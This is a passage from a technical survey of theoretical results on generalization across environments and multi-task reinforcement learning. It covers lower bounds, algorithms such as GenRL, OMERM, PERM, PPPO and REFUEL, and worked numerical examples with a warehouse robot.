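The proof builds the features without reference to the rewards, so they can express a good policy but give no information about which policy that is. Each state gets its own unit vector z, and any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular. The features of the first action are (z, 1, 0) and those of the second are (0, 1, 1). Suppose that in some environment the best action is the first one in the state on the shared path, and the second one in the corresponding states of the ordinary branches. The weights (z, 0, 1/2), with z taken from the state on the shared path, choose correctly in both cases. In that state the first action scores 1 and the second 1/2. In the other states the first scores at most 1/50 and the second still scores 1/2. Similar weights cover the remaining combinations.

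The exponent in the theorem is larger than this construction supports. A learner can find the rewarded leaf in one ordinary branch, then check the same position in every other branch with one query each. The special branch is the one where the reward is missing. This takes about 2^(H/2) queries, the number of branches, rather than 2^H. The number of queries is still exponential in H (about 560 trillion in the example). Starting the branches lower in the tree would bring the exponent closer to H but would require larger individual rewards.

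Because the transitions are the same in all environments, a policy's average value over D equals its value in a single environment with averaged rewards. Averaging shrinks the rewards in the ordinary branches to almost nothing, leaving a significant reward only on the shared path. The learner therefore has to find one good path in a tree with about 2^100 states. Each environment is easy on its own only because it adds a reward to every branch, and these added rewards nearly vanish in the average.

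### Other versions of the theorem

The same result holds if the rewards are identical and the transitions differ by an amount of order 1/H. In this version, the top half is a tree and the bottom half consists of corridors, one below each leaf. All corridors lead to a state that gives reward 1. In most of them, each step sends the agent to a worthless state with probability 10/H, so for H = 100 the agent gets through 50 steps about once in 200 attempts. The corridor below the shared leaf is safe in every environment, and one corridor in each ordinary branch is safe only in the current environment. A small probability of jumping straight to the rewarding state, 1/H^(k−1) per step, marks the routes to the safe corridors, and a learner can use it to solve one environment. The branches start at level H/4 here, so the number of branches gives an exponent of about H/4.

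Malik and colleagues also consider an agent that trains in some environments and then has to adapt quickly to a new one. Without training, the agent can solve the new environment in about A × H^k queries, so training is useful only if it reduces this number. They prove that any algorithm that achieves a reduction, and comes within 1/4 of the best linear policy at least half the time, must use an exponential number of queries in training. Training can help only by revealing the location of the shared goal, since the other good paths move with each new environment. In the example, solving a new environment from scratch takes about two million queries, so a training phase of 560 trillion queries would reduce the total only after some 280 million new environments.

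These environments all share one set of states, but in practice environments often don't. Two warehouses with different lighting, for example, produce different camera images, so engineers train a feature map that sends similar situations to the same vector. Malik and colleagues point out that their lower bounds also apply to this harder problem. If a feature map exists that would make generalization efficient, learning that map must be inefficient in the worst case.

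In the tree, the features describe good policies but not the dynamics. Every state and action leads to its own next state, so the rank of the transition matrix is as high as the number of states, and the tree is not a low-rank MDP with a small d. The theorem therefore does not rule out efficient learning in the low-rank environments that Cheng and colleagues study, where the shared features determine the transitions.

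### Strong Proximity and GenRL

The shared policy in the tree is optimal from the starting state, but it does not help an agent in an ordinary branch. *Strong Proximity* rules this out by requiring the shared policy to be within α of optimal from every state in every environment. This condition is much stricter for the warehouses. If the robot starts beside a pad that exists only in its building, walking to the shared pad on the far side reduces its reward, so Strong Proximity does not hold for small α.

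Under this condition, Malik and colleagues proved an upper bound for an algorithm called GenRL. It needs only online access. It also needs a routine that estimates, to within β, the best value obtainable from a given state in a given environment. GenRL builds a list of H actions, one step at a time:

1. At step t, it draws n environments from D.
2. In each environment, and for each of the A actions, it starts a new episode and replays the actions it has already chosen. This brings it to the same state every time, because the transitions are deterministic and shared.
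3. It takes the action, records the reward, and adds the routine's estimate of the best value from the next state.
4. It averages these totals over the n environments, adds the action with the highest average to the list, and moves on to step t + 1.

With

n = (H²/ε²) log(2HA/δ)

environments per step, GenRL returns a policy whose average value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best. For a robot with H = 10 and A = 4 that never slips, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 give about 74,000 warehouses per step and 740,000 in all, with four episodes in each. Neither S nor d appears in n, so a robot with a million camera images would need no more warehouses than one with 20 squares.

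GenRL can fail because it averages each environment's own optimal value, and a single policy may not be able to achieve that average. In the tree, every branch contains a path with value 1 in every environment, so all the averages in the top half are 1 and GenRL has no basis for choosing a branch. Strong Proximity prevents this because the shared policy is nearly optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, which keeps the averages close to that policy's values.

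The proof allows a loss of ε/H + 2α + 3β at each step, so the error terms grow with H. With α = β = 0.01, they come to 0.6 out of a possible 1 when H = 10. When H = 100 they come to 6, and the guarantee is meaningless. Malik and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the β term entirely. In some cases, an algorithm limited to q queries must lose βH/log₂(50q) with probability at least 1/2. Their example is a tree in which one state out of every 50q keeps the full value and the rest lose β, but the routine's permitted error makes them all look the same. For H = 100, β = 0.01 and a million queries, this unavoidable loss is about 0.04, far below the 3 that the upper bound allows. They call the β term tight up to a logarithmic factor in H, and leave open whether the α term is necessary.

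The size of the reward differences, ξᵣ, does not appear in the guarantee, so rewards may vary by any amount as long as one policy stays close to optimal from every state. Malik and colleagues take this as evidence that comparing rewards and transitions entry by entry, as the simulation lemma does, is the wrong way to measure whether environments are similar enough to share a policy.

The restriction to deterministic and identical transitions is severe, and excludes the robot whose moves fail one time in ten, since replaying the same actions would not always take it to the same square. Malik and colleagues describe the result as a preliminary condition in a toy setting, and justify the setting by noting that their lower bound already holds there.

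### How much a worst case rules out

Theorem 1 rules out any general guarantee that assumes only that the environments are weakly proximate and easy to solve separately. It does not imply that distributions in practice are hard, because the tree needs a number of states exponential in H, decoys that are equally good in every branch, and probability spread evenly over a very large number of environments. As with Proposition 3.2, the difficulty would disappear if one environment had nearly all the probability.

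Similar, older results on learning with an imperfect simulator give some idea of which features of a problem cause the difficulty. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) considers a grid in which the agent has to get past a row of obstacles through a single gate. The simulator is wrong at only one state-action pair, the gate, where it shows another obstacle. It is still useless, because the agent has to try the obstacles one by one. The simulator's error is large and in one place, whereas the differences in the tree are small and spread over many places.

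Jiang then excluded such cases by requiring that the simulator stay optimistic, meaning that its best value is at least the real one, after we correct any subset of its errors. Optimism before correction is not enough, because anyone could make a useless simulator optimistic by adding a gate at a random spot, and the agent would be back with the useless simulator once it discovered the mistake. Jiang's algorithm follows the simulator's best policy and replaces the simulator's predictions with observed frequencies wherever the real outcomes differ. With m wrong state-action pairs, it needs about m(m + log(1/δ))H⁴/ε³ episodes, regardless of the number of states.

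How much a nearby environment helps also depends on how clearly it separates good actions from bad ones. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves that an approximate model can be as good as the real one if the best action in each state is better than the next best by a wide enough margin, because the model then rules out every other action. If all actions tie in the model, learning takes as many samples in the worst case as starting from scratch. The top half of the tree is an extreme case, since both actions have an optimal value of 1 in every environment.

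### Between the two conditions

Malik and colleagues conclude that a condition both necessary and sufficient for efficient generalization lies somewhere between Weak and Strong Proximity, unless we assume even more about how easy the individual environments are. Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to be near-optimal in every state, but their proof uses that policy only in the states that GenRL reaches and those one action away. This doesn't directly give a weaker condition that one could check, because the learner can't know in advance which states those will be.

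Later work has mostly changed the assumptions instead of closing the gap. Ye and colleagues describe the setting of Malik and colleagues as restricted, and do not assume a shared optimal policy or deterministic transitions. For linear policies, their bound on the number of environments would be moderate even in the tree, but their bound on the episodes in each environment grows with S², which is extremely large there, so the two results are compatible. The tree is hard because the learner has to search its states, and sampling more environments does not shorten that search. Other lower bounds, for transferring features without a simulator and for latent MDPs, have different causes.

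In *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) assume that environments share dynamics instead of a policy. States and actions are lists of features, and the transition probabilities split into a part shared by all environments, such as the laws of motion, and a part specific to each one. The agent explores some of the environments without rewards and must then plan for any task in any of them. Under their structural assumptions, a simple algorithm does this with a polynomial number of samples, though some error remains however much data the agent collects.

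## Upper bounds for one policy fixed before deployment

The impossibility proofs do not rule out positive results if the benchmark is the single policy that performs best on average and the number of samples can grow with the number of states. The problem then resembles supervised learning, in which a learner uses labelled examples to pick a rule meant to work on new ones.

### Environments as data points

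We can choose a policy the way we might choose a classifier, by scoring each candidate on n samples and keeping the one with the best average. The samples are environments instead of labelled images, and the score is V(π, M), which lies between 0 and 1 if we cap the total reward of an episode at 1.

Suppose the pad is behind the left door in 55% of warehouses and behind the right door in the rest. Always going left earns 0.55 on average, and always going right earns 0.45. It takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 warehouses to tell which policy is better, and running more episodes in each warehouse does not lower that number.

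The analogy is imperfect because a labelled image can be used to score every classifier, while an episode is informative only about policies that would have visited the same states and taken the same actions. The learner therefore has to estimate the policies' scores by running episodes, which requires additional samples.

### The three-term split

Ye and colleagues keep the two costs apart. Let True(π) be the average value of π over D, and Sample(π) its average value over the n sampled environments. Let π\* be the policy that maximizes True, π̄ the one that maximizes Sample, and π̂ the one that the algorithm returns. The loss of π̂ is

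True(π\*) − True(π̂) = [True(π\*) − Sample(π\*)] + [Sample(π\*) − Sample(π̄)] + [Sample(π̄) − Sample(π̂)] + [Sample(π̂) − True(π̂)].

The second bracket is never positive, because π̄ has the highest sample average. The first and last are generalization terms, the differences between a policy's average in the sample and its average over D. The third is the training term, the amount by which the algorithm falls short of the best policy for the sampled environments. If each of these three is at most ε/3, the loss is at most ε.

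The first bracket is easy to bound, at order 1/√n, because π\* doesn't depend on the sample. For the last bracket, we need a bound that holds for all policies at once, because the algorithm chose π̂ using the sample.

To get such a bound, Ye and colleagues cover the policy class with N policies, so that every policy is within ε/(12H) of one of them. Swapping a policy for its neighbour changes its value by at most H × ε/(12H) = ε/12 in any environment. This happens once in the sample average and once in the true average, so it uses up ε/6 of the permitted ε/3. Sampling error has to fit in the other ε/6. With probability at least 5/6, it is at most √(2 log(12N)/n) for all N policies, so

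n = 72 log(12N)/ε²

environments are enough, which is the earlier rate of log N/ε² with its constant.

The earlier figures of 80,000 warehouses for the tabular robot and 500 for a controller with five parameters left out the factor of 72 and the logarithms inside log N. For all memoryless policies, log N is of order HSA log(1 + A/r), where r is the radius of the cover. With r = 0.1/120, log N is about 6,800 and n is about 49 million. For the controller, if the parameter vector has length at most 1 and the action probabilities change no faster than the parameters, log N is at most about 39 and n is about 300,000.

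The tabular figure can be reduced by considering only deterministic policies. The average value is linear in the action probabilities at each state and step, so putting all the probability on one well-chosen action never lowers it, and some deterministic policy has the highest average value. The robot has 4²⁰⁰ deterministic policies, since it chooses one of four actions for each of 20 squares at each of ten steps, and the logarithm of that number is about 277. A finite class needs no cover, so the full ε/3 can be allotted to sampling error, and n falls to about 500,000.

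Doubling the floor area doubles the number of warehouses the bound requires for the tabular robot but doesn't change it for the controller. For a neural network with a million parameters, the bound requires on the order of 100 million warehouses at ε = 0.1, so it is of little practical use for large networks.

### OMERM

The training term is the job of an algorithm that Ye and colleagues call OMERM, for Optimistic Model-based Empirical Risk Minimization. It works with finite states and actions and only needs online access:

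1. It draws n environments from D and keeps them throughout training.
2. In each environment, it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities for every state, action and step from the episodes so far.
3. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward. The bonus is proportional to √(S/m) for a combination the agent has tried m times. Working backwards from the last step, it can then compute an optimistic value, capped at 1, for any policy in any of the environments.
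4. It selects the policy with the highest average optimistic value over the n environments.
5. It plays that policy for one episode in every environment, updates the counts and returns to step 2.

After K rounds it returns one of the K policies at random.

The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, every policy's optimistic value is at least its true value. The selected policy's optimistic average is therefore at least Sample(π̄). If its actual return is lower than π̄'s, the difference must come from bonuses on the states it visits. Playing the policy raises the counts there and shrinks those bonuses, so the algorithm won't keep selecting a bad policy for long.

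Summing the bonuses shows that the average shortfall over K rounds is of order √(H²S²A/K), up to logarithms. By Markov's inequality, a randomly chosen round has at most six times the average shortfall with probability at least 5/6. This gives

K of order H²S²A log(SAH)/ε²

episodes in each environment, and the whole guarantee holds with probability at least 2/3.

For the robot at ε = 0.1, the formula gives the earlier figure of 100 million episodes per warehouse. Without the logarithm it gives 16 million, 200 times the 80,000 episodes that suffice to solve a single warehouse to the same accuracy. One factor of S in the formula comes from the bonus, which allows for errors in all S next-state probabilities at once. Ye and colleagues don't show that this many episodes are necessary. Running 100 million episodes in each of 80,000 warehouses takes 8 trillion in total.

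Step 4 is the NP-hard planning problem described earlier. For parameterised policies, Ye and colleagues suggest gradient descent, which may stop at a suboptimal policy.

Because this guarantee is limited, they advise that if a large loss in the actual environment is unacceptable, it is better to find a training environment close to it and improve the policy there than to train on a diverse set and hope that the result generalizes.

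### Recorded data without labels

OMERM needs to interact with the training environments. In the offline setting of Wang and colleagues, the agent has only K recorded episodes from each of n sampled environments, and the policies that collected them may be arbitrary.

If nobody recorded which environment each episode came from, the pooled data look exactly like data from one environment, the "average MDP". Let μ(s, a) be the frequency with which the collector in a given environment reaches state s and takes action a. The transition probabilities of the average MDP are

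P̄(s′ | s, a) = E[μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)] / E[μ(s, a)],

where E averages over environments, and the rewards follow the same pattern. An environment therefore counts more for the actions its collector favoured. The table works this out for the earlier three-action example by Wang and colleagues, with the two environments named v and w and equally likely, and with 10% as the share of the second action in v.

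| Action | Reward in v | Share of the data in v | Reward in w | Share of the data in w | Reward in the pooled data | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 90% | −1 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10% | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | −1 | 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The best action has the lowest value in the average MDP. More data would not help, because the collectors never recorded the failures of the first and third actions. Wang and colleagues also bound the loss of a standard offline algorithm on pooled data. Their bound has one term that shrinks as K grows and one that does not. The second term is twice the largest difference between a policy's value in the average MDP and its true average value.

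They suggest this helps explain why offline reinforcement learning generalized worse than plain imitation of the recorded behaviour in experiments by Mediratta and colleagues (2023). The example supports this idea only slightly, since an agent that imitated the pooled data would take the second action 5% of the time and earn 0.025 on average, compared with 0 for the offline learner.

Labels would not solve the problem in this example either, because the data contain no trial of the second action in w. An agent that assumes the worst about untried actions would still choose the first or the third. Labels matter more when episodes have several steps.

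Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors, one leading to a dark room and one to a lit room. In the first warehouse the dark room is on the left and has a pad. In the second it is on the right and has no pad. The lit room never has a pad. Going left earns 1 in the first warehouse and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5, while going right earns 0 in both. If the collectors chose doors by coin toss and we pool their data, each door leads to the dark room half the time and the dark room has a pad half the time, so both doors appear to be worth 0.25. If episodes are labeled by warehouse, we can evaluate each door in each warehouse and get the correct averages of 0.5 for left and 0 for right. The agent only has to know which episodes came from the same warehouse, not how the warehouses differ.

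### Pessimistic evaluation and PERM

OMERM can add a bonus to its value estimates because it corrects an overestimate by playing the overestimated policy. An offline agent can't do this, so Wang and colleagues subtract an uncertainty term Γ instead. For each environment, they work backwards from the last step. They estimate the reward plus the value of the next state from that environment's data, subtract Γ(s, a), and replace negative results with 0. Γ is large enough that, with high probability, the result is a lower bound on the policy's true value.

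For example, suppose Γ is 1/√m after m trials. An action that earned 1 in each of its four trials gets a value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An action that averaged 0.8 over 10,000 trials gets 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79, so the agent prefers the second action.

Pessimistic empirical risk minimization, or PERM, computes these lower bounds for every policy in every environment and returns the policy with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

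7√(2 log(6N/δ)/n) + (2/n) Σᵢ Σₕ Eᵢ[Γᵢ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where N is the covering number and Eᵢ is the average over episodes that π\* would play in environment i. Wang and colleagues allow rewards of up to 1 per step, but the first term is correct as printed only if a whole episode yields at most 1. With their rewards, the proof needs an additional factor of H.

The first term is again the generalization error, which requires the same order of log N/ε² environments. The second measures how well the data cover π\*. The data need not cover the policy that PERM returns, because that policy's true sample average is at least its pessimistic average, which is at least the pessimistic average of π\*.

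The data must cover the best single policy in each environment, and expert demonstrations may not do that. In the earlier ten-step example, experts who know their environment always go left in the first environment and right in the second, so they never take the safe action, which is the best memoryless choice. From such data, PERM would always go left and earn 6 instead of 7, no matter how many episodes the experts recorded.

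For linear MDPs with known features, Wang and colleagues show that the coverage term is at most ε if the collectors explore every direction of the feature space and K, the number of episodes recorded in each environment, is of order d³H⁴ log N/ε². With d = 5, H = 10, ε = 1 (one lost reward per episode) and the five-parameter controller, K is about 6 million episodes per warehouse, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms.

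PERM must keep a model for each of the n environments, which is impractical when n is large. Wang and colleagues therefore analyse a version that merges the environments into m groups and treats each group as one average MDP. This adds an error term to the bound that grows with how much merging distorts the values of policies. Grouping therefore saves computation but loses some of the benefit of labels.

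### PPPO

The second algorithm, pessimistic proximal policy optimization (PPPO), goes through the environments one after another. It starts with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. In each environment, it evaluates the current policy pessimistically, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αQ), where Q is the action's pessimistic value and α is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At the end, it returns one of the n policies at random.

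The stated bound has the same coverage term as PERM's, up to constants, but its generalization term is of order H√(log A/n). This term has no covering number because each policy depends only on earlier environments, so the next environment is independent of it. For the robot at ε = 0.1, the term gives 14,000 warehouses, ignoring constants, and the number would be the same with a million camera images instead of 20 squares.

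However, the proof has a gap. It adds up changes in the policy from one environment to the next and cancels them against each other, which works only if π\* visits each state as often in one environment as in any other. This is true when the environments share transition probabilities and differ only in rewards.

If the transitions differ between environments, the bound can be false. Suppose there are a million equally likely warehouses, and in each one the robot's first move takes it to a room that exists in no other warehouse. The robot then picks one of two doors, one of which hides the pad. The best single policy opens the right door in every room and earns 1. With H = 2, A = 2, plentiful data and 10,000 training warehouses, the bound gives a loss of at most 0.17. But in 99% of new warehouses the room did not appear in training, so PPPO can only guess and loses about 0.5. PERM's bound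 avoids this because its covering number grows with the number of rooms. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the two guarantees can be unified, and the example shows that a general guarantee has to depend on the number of states in some way.

### When the policy can read the context

The results so far assume that the policy does not take the environment's identity as input. If it takes the context as input, the irreducible regret is zero, so a guarantee in expectation is also a guarantee in instance.

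With a finite number of contexts, the agent can learn each one it meets. If there are 1,000 possible contexts, about 3,700 sampled warehouses are enough, for any D, to reduce the expected probability of meeting an unseen context to 10% or less. The number of samples grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because the agent no longer has to average across environments.

Most physical contexts, such as friction or mass, are continuous, so the agent will never see the same value twice, and some assumption has to connect nearby contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) describes an approach by Modi and colleagues (2018), who assume that environments change continuously with the context. Their algorithm trains in contexts spread over the whole range and, in each new context, uses the policy from a nearby training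 context. As in the simulation lemma, the bound on the resulting loss grows in proportion to the distance between the two contexts.

Chapman and colleagues use derivatives to train in a single context, c₀. They assume that with each transition the agent observes how the reward and the next state would change if the context changed slightly. Engineers often have this information because they know the equations of motion and are unsure only about the parameters.

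For example, a push of force 1 changes the speed of a cart of mass 1 by 1, and the derivative of this change with respect to mass is −1. For a mass of 1.1, the method predicts a change of 0.9, while the true change is 0.909 and the uncorrected sample gives 1. For a mass of 1.2, the corrected prediction is off by 0.033 and the uncorrected one by 0.167. Doubling the difference in mass roughly quadruples the corrected error and doubles the uncorrected one.

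Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the error in the value of each state and action is of order ‖c − c₀‖². If this error is at most η for all sufficiently smooth policies, a policy that is ε-optimal in the approximate environments is within 2η + 2ε of optimal in the real ones.

To see how much sampling this can replace, suppose each context parameter ranges from 0 to 1, and compare a loss equal to the distance to the nearest training context with a loss equal to the square of that distance. To keep the loss within 0.01, the linear case needs 50 training values per parameter and the squared case needs five. With six parameters, the linear case needs 15.6 billion training contexts and the squared case needs 15,625.

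The theorem has a strict condition on the discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed. If the next state changes one-for-one with the current state, and the policy's actions change as fast as the state, γ must be below 1/2, so rewards more than a few steps ahead count for almost nothing. The proof also assumes that the reward and dynamics are smooth, which excludes a robot that hits a wall in one context and just misses it in another.

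### Memory and shared features

OMERM, PERM and PPPO compete with the best memoryless policy, so none of them can reach the higher value of a policy that learns about its environment during the episode. The supervised-learning argument would also cover policies with memory, but the policy class would be enormous. The tabular robot can have more than 10¹⁷ histories by its tenth step, and log N would be at least that large for a class of policies that choose an action separately for each history.

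These bounds also don't use what the environments have in common. OMERM keeps separate counts for each warehouse, so what it learns about slippery floors in the first doesn't reduce the 100 million episodes it needs in the second. In the linear MDPs of Wang and colleagues, all environments have the same known features, but PERM still fits separate weights to each environment's data, and the number of episodes it needs per environment does not fall as n grows. If the features were shared but unknown, episodes from every warehouse would carry information about the same φ, so learning it could take fewer episodes per warehouse.

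## Upper bounds for learning features shared by several environments

Suppose a company runs n warehouses and wants a good policy for each. The agent knows which warehouse it is in and may use a different policy in each, so we can measure its loss against each warehouse's own optimum. The warehouses share a feature map that the agent has to learn, and each has a few parameters of its own that determine how the features translate into rewards and next states. An agent that pools its data needs samples to learn the feature map only once, plus samples to learn each warehouse's parameters, whereas an agent that learned the warehouses one by one would have to learn the map n times.

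### Linear features

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL*, do this calculation for linear features. In their setting, the agent knows d₀ raw features of every state and action, and the values it needs for planning are weighted sums of these features. Only d combinations of the raw features matter, and they are the same in every environment. For example, a robot might have 100 sensor readings, and five combinations of them might determine the value of every move in every warehouse.

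At each step of the episode, an agent that learns 100 warehouses separately must estimate 100 weights for each one, or 10,000 in all. An agent that learns them jointly must estimate the 500 numbers that define the five combinations, plus five weights per warehouse, or 1,000 in all.

These counts carry over to the regret. Over K episodes in each of n environments, with values between 0 and 1 and logarithms left out, the bounds on total regret are

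- H√(nKd₀ × nd₀) for separate learning,
- H√(nKd₀ × (nd + d₀d)) for joint learning.

In the example, joint learning reduces the regret to √(1,000/10,000), or 32%, of what it is when each warehouse is learned separately. Because regret grows with √K, the agent reaches a given average loss in a tenth of the episodes. The reduction is larger when n is larger. With six warehouses, the agent has to estimate 530 numbers instead of 600, but with 1,000 warehouses it has to estimate 5,500 instead of 100,000. The ratio of these two counts can't fall below d/d₀, a twentieth here, because every warehouse needs its own five weights.

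The algorithm fits the weights of all environments together by least squares, requiring them to lie in a common d-dimensional subspace. Among all sets of weights that fit the data almost as well as the best fit, it picks the one with the highest predicted total value and chooses actions based on it. It needs fewer samples because the shared subspace leaves a smaller range of weights that fit the data. The estimated and true weight matrices both have rank at most d, so they differ in at most 2d directions, and noise can cause errors only in those directions.

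The factor d₀ outside the brackets remains, however. An agent that knew the five combinations in advance would have a regret of order Hnd√K, which is 5% of the regret of separate learning. The bound for joint learning never falls below 22%, because the agent still explores in 100 dimensions. It can't tell that two actions have the same five features until it has tried them. Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches up to a factor of √H when n is at most d₀. For larger n, there is a gap between the bounds of up to √(d₀/d), or 4.5 in the example, and they conjecture that the upper bound is correct.

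### Feature maps of any form

Linear functions of the pixels are unlikely to give a robot with a camera useful features. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) allows φ to come from any class Φ, such as the neural networks of a given shape. It measures the size of Φ by its covering number N, and the difficulty of exploration by the eluder dimension e. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of inputs in which a function's value at each input can't be predicted from its values at the earlier ones. For linear functions of d₀ features, e is about d₀.

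The regret bound is of order H√(nKe × (nd + log N)). The environments' own weights again contribute nd, and log N comes from learning the shared map. If log N = 10,000, d = 5 and there are 100 environments, the factor in parentheses is 10,500. Learning each environment separately with the same algorithm would make it 100 × 10,005, about a hundred times as large. The saving is almost proportional to n while nd is much smaller than log N. The two terms are equal here at n = 2,000.

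Lu and colleagues report a larger saving in episodes, a factor of about ne. The extra factor of e comes from comparing their result with a looser bound for single environments, not from sharing features.

Comparing two upper bounds can't show that separate learning is worse, because the bound for separate learning might be loose. Lu and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound for one-step problems. It applies when the optimal policy is easy to confuse with about e others, each of which makes a mistake only in a situation where the earlier ones don't. Any algorithm that learns the environments separately has a regret of at least order ne√K in some of these cases. Joint learning has a regret of at most order e√(dnK) as long as learning the map accounts for most of the regret, so its regret is lower once n exceeds d.

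### How REFUEL pools its data

In a low-rank MDP, the shared features determine the transition probabilities, so an agent can use them to build a model of each environment. The algorithm that Cheng and colleagues propose, REFUEL, does this without seeing any rewards. Once it has the models, it can compute a policy for any reward function. It works in rounds:

1. In each environment, it plays H episodes, one for each step h. It follows that environment's exploration policy until step h − 1, then takes two actions at random and records the transition at step h.
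2. It searches for the one φ and the n separate μ's that together make all the recorded transitions most likely.
3. In each environment, it gives every state and action a bonus of about α/√m, up to a cap. Here m is the effective number of times the agent has tried actions with similar estimated features in that environment, and α is a constant.
4. It chooses n new exploration policies together so that they collect as much bonus as possible. For each step, it squares the expected bonus in every environment, adds the squares and takes the root. The total over all steps is the quantity it maximizes.
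5. It stops when twice this total, plus a term that shrinks from round to round, is at most nε.

The agent needs the random actions because it doesn't know the features at first, so it can't tell which actions are alike. The stopping rule works because the total bonus is an upper bound on the errors in the models. If the largest total bonus any policy can collect is small, then the models' errors are small under every policy.

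Pooling data across the n environments reduces the amount needed to find the most likely model. If Φ and Ψ are the sets of candidates for φ and μ, separate learning chooses among (|Φ||Ψ|)ⁿ combinations. Joint learning chooses among only |Φ||Ψ|ⁿ, because the environments share φ. The data needed depends on the logarithm of the number of combinations, so log|Φ| counts once instead of n times.

### What additional environments save

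REFUEL comes with the guarantee that, with high probability, the learned policies are within ε of optimal on average over the n environments, for any reward functions that give at most 1 per episode. The number of episodes in each environment is at most of order

[H³d²A²/n + H⁵A³/(dn) + H³d⁴A + H⁵dA² + H⁵d³A] / ε².

The table gives the size of each term for a robot with H = 10, A = 4 and d = 5, before dividing by ε².

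| Term | With 1 environment | With 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| H³d²A²/n | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| H⁵A³/(dn) | 1,280,000 | 12,800 |
| H³d⁴A | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 |
| H⁵dA² | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| H⁵d³A | 50,000,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Total | 62.2 million | 60.5 million |

A hundred environments reduce the robot's count by less than 3%. The terms without n come from exploration. Each environment has its own transition probabilities, so the agent has to visit every feature direction in each one, and episodes in the others can't replace those visits.

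Cheng and colleagues compare their bound with H⁵d⁴A²/ε², which Uehara and colleagues proved in 2021 for a single environment. Of the five terms in REFUEL's bound, only H⁵A³/(dn) can exceed the earlier bound, so joint learning has the smaller bound once the number of environments n is of order A/d⁵. For the robot, A/d⁵ is 4/3,125, so one environment is enough. With n = 1, REFUEL's bound is 62 million, compared with 1 billion for the earlier one. This improvement can't come from sharing, because there is only one environment, so it must come from a better algorithm or a better proof.

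The threshold exceeds 1 only when the number of actions is very large. For a shop that recommends one of a million products, with d = 5, it is 320 environments. That number is optimistic because the formula leaves out logarithms that can be large. The theorem covers only failure probabilities δ below 1/|Ψ|^min(n, A/d²), so log(1/δ) is at least min(n, A/d²) × log|Ψ|. For the shop, the threshold therefore omits a factor of at least 320 log|Ψ|.

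The comparison is also out of date. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for one environment, RAFFLE, which needs H³d²A(d² + A)/ε² episodes. For the robot, that is 2.9 million/ε², about a twentieth of what REFUEL needs in each of 100 environments. REFUEL's bound is smaller only if d exceeds H² and A exceeds H²d²/(d − H²). With H = 10, this requires more than 100 features and more than 40,000 actions.

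Under current bounds, it is usually better to run RAFFLE separately in each environment, though this may be due to a weakness in the analysis. Much of RAFFLE's advantage comes from limiting the estimated value to 1 at every step, and the same rule might improve the joint algorithm. It is also unclear how many samples sharing could save. The 2023 paper proves a lower bound of HdA/ε² for one environment. For the robot, this is 200/ε², less than 1/10,000 of RAFFLE's upper bound.

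### The environment that does worst

REFUEL guarantees an average loss of at most ε over a fixed list of n environments, so the loss in one of them can be as large as nε. The regret bounds of Hu and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues have the same weakness because they limit only the total loss over all environments.

To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in each of 100 warehouses, we would need to run REFUEL with ε = 0.001 instead of 0.1, which multiplies the number of episodes by n², or 10,000. Separate learning does not need this correction because its guarantee already holds for each environment. With the correction, REFUEL needs fewer episodes for the robot than the 2021 single-environment bound when there are at most four environments, and more when there are five or more.

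### Environments that differ only in rewards

If the warehouses have the same floor and differ only in where the pads are, every episode is informative about all of them. This is why the algorithm of Chen and Zhang, which doesn't use features, needs only about SAH³ log n/ε² episodes for n reward functions. It finds a good policy for every one of them, not only on average, by shifting attention towards those on which the agent is doing badly:

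1. The algorithm keeps a weight for each reward function, equal at first. In each learning episode, it draws a reward function according to the weights and plays the policy that looks best for it under optimistic estimates. It also records the policies it would have played for the others.
2. It plays each of the policies from step 1 eight more times and uses only these new episodes to compute a cautious estimate of the value of every recorded policy.
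3. For each reward function, it takes the gap between the optimistic and the cautious estimate and multiplies the weight by exp(gap/H). Then it begins the next phase.

A reward function with a persistently large gap soon has most of the weight, so the agent mainly optimizes that function until the gap shrinks. About H log n/ε phases are enough, up to logarithmic factors, so the guarantee for every reward function adds a factor of log n. This works because all the episodes improve the same estimate of the transition probabilities. In REFUEL's setting, an episode in one environment improves only the shared part of the models for the other environments.

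Earlier algorithms had the same main term but needed a long warm-up, which added another term to their bounds. For the robot with 20 squares, at ε = 1 out of a possible 10, this additional term is S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε in the bound of Li and colleagues, or 41 trillion episodes before logarithms. Ridel and Cohen reduced it to S²AH⁴/ε, or 16 million. Chen and Zhang removed it, which leaves about 370,000 episodes for 100 reward functions, again before the remaining logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of order SAH³ min(log n, S)/ε², so the rate is optimal for up to about e^S reward functions, or 485 million for the robot. Beyond that, exploring without regard to rewards takes fewer episodes. It needs S²AH³/ε², or 1.6 million, and covers all possible reward functions.

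### Rewards with few underlying factors

Rewards can also be related across environments. For example, the rewards of several robots in one building might all depend on energy use, safety and speed, with different weights for each robot. Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, assume that all environments have the same transition probabilities and that each reward is a weighted sum of d₀ known features. They also assume that the matrix of weights, with one row per environment, has rank d, so every reward is a weighted sum of the same d underlying rewards.

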